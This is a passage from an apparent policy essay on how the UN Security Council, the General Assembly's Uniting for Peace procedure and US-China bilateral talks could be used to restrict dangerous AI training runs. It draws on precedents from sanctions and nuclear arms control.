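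Such a resolution could not make the United States or China obey. If either breached it, the matter would go back to the Council, where that state could veto any response. The resolution would also do little about a training run that the American or Chinese government had approved, because the five permanent members would be unlikely to agree to a text that outlawed their own companies' main projects. In September 2026 the United States was telling the Council that it wanted no new global controls on AI, so even the milder version would first require a change in US policy.

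The two sanctions disputes suggest how to write such a text if the chance comes. Monitors with a yearly mandate are easy to abolish, so the inspectors' mandate should last as long as the duties do. The Secretary-General should be able to appoint them without every member's consent. The text could also include, from the start, Liberia's suggestion that the Secretariat report whenever a committee cannot meet. Each of these provisions would be harder to negotiate than it sounds, because a permanent member's willingness to vote yes depends partly on its power to obstruct later.

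A reverse veto would go further. Suppose the United States and China agreed that an embargo on advanced chips would fall on either of them after a complaint, unless the Council voted within thirty days to stop it. Either country could then complain about the other's project and veto the resolution to stop the embargo. In 2015 the permanent members accepted this mechanism for sanctions on Iran. It is very hard to imagine the United States or China accepting it for sanctions on itself, since its main rival could then impose them alone.

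### Uniting for Peace

The Soviet Union ended its boycott of the Security Council in August 1950 and was soon blocking further decisions on the Korean War. That November the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted Resolution 377, known as Uniting for Peace. The Assembly decided that it would take up any apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression on which the Council had failed to act because the permanent members disagreed. If the Assembly is not in session, nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can call an emergency session to meet within 24 hours. The Council's vote is procedural, so a permanent member cannot veto it.

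The Assembly has used the procedure against permanent members. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed resolutions on their attack on Egypt, and the Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force. Both withdrew within weeks, though American pressure on the British pound probably did more than the vote. In March 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia leave Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw. The closest precedent for sanctions is from May 1951, when the Assembly recommended that states stop selling arms, oil and strategic materials to Communist China, which was then fighting UN forces in Korea and had no UN seat. Many Western governments complied because they already wanted to restrict this trade.

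All of these were recommendations. In its 1962 opinion on peacekeeping expenses, the International Court of Justice held that the Council's responsibility for peace is "primary" but not exclusive, so the Assembly may deal with it too, but that only the Council can order coercive action. If the Assembly recommended an embargo on A's AI industry, C could join it or keep trading with A, and A would have no duty to stop its training run. Under Resolution 377, the Assembly may recommend armed force "in the case of a breach of the peace or act of aggression", but not for a mere threat to the peace, so a dangerous training run would not qualify.

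The General Assembly may also lack the votes. Its recommendations on peace and security need two thirds of the members voting yes or no. The draft on civilian AI that an Assembly committee approved in November 2026 won only 58 percent of those votes, even though its requests were very modest. An embargo on American AI companies would be harder still to pass because many of the governments voting on it buy their chips and software from the United States.

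Even so, a large majority in the Assembly could ask the International Court for an advisory opinion, set up its own investigation, or begin negotiations on a treaty. A would not have to cooperate with the investigators or sign the treaty, but it would have to refuse in public.

### Agreements between the United States and China

The remaining route, direct talks between the United States and China, does not need the Council's approval. On 25 September 2026, after Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November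 2026. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed in a single sentence that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

A dialogue obliges neither government to limit anything. If the talks produced a treaty, it could bind both to cap training runs, report accidents and admit each other's inspectors, and each government could impose the rules on its companies through its own laws. The treaty would not bind other states, so a developer in one of them could go ahead with a project that the two governments would refuse to license as unsafe. States outside the treaty would also have no right to complain if the two relaxed the rules together.

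The permanent members have always handled limits on their own nuclear weapons outside the Council. The Council never ordered the United States or the Soviet Union to reduce its arsenal, but the two negotiated limits from 1972 on, and in 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let inspectors watch. Each side had a reason to comply because the other could stop complying too. That incentive worked well for decades and then weakened. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

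Reciprocal limits on AI would be harder to negotiate than limits on missiles, which satellites can count. But only the two strongest AI powers would have to agree, and neither would need its veto to avoid limits it had not accepted. If they agreed, they could take the agreement to the Council, as the six powers did with the Iran agreement in 2015, and have it make matching rules binding on everyone else. State D would then have to obey rules written by two governments that could veto any penalty for breaking them. D's diplomats would recognize this arrangement from the nuclear treaty, and Pakistan and Cuba would probably repeat the objections they made in 2004. D might still prefer this to no agreement between the two powers.
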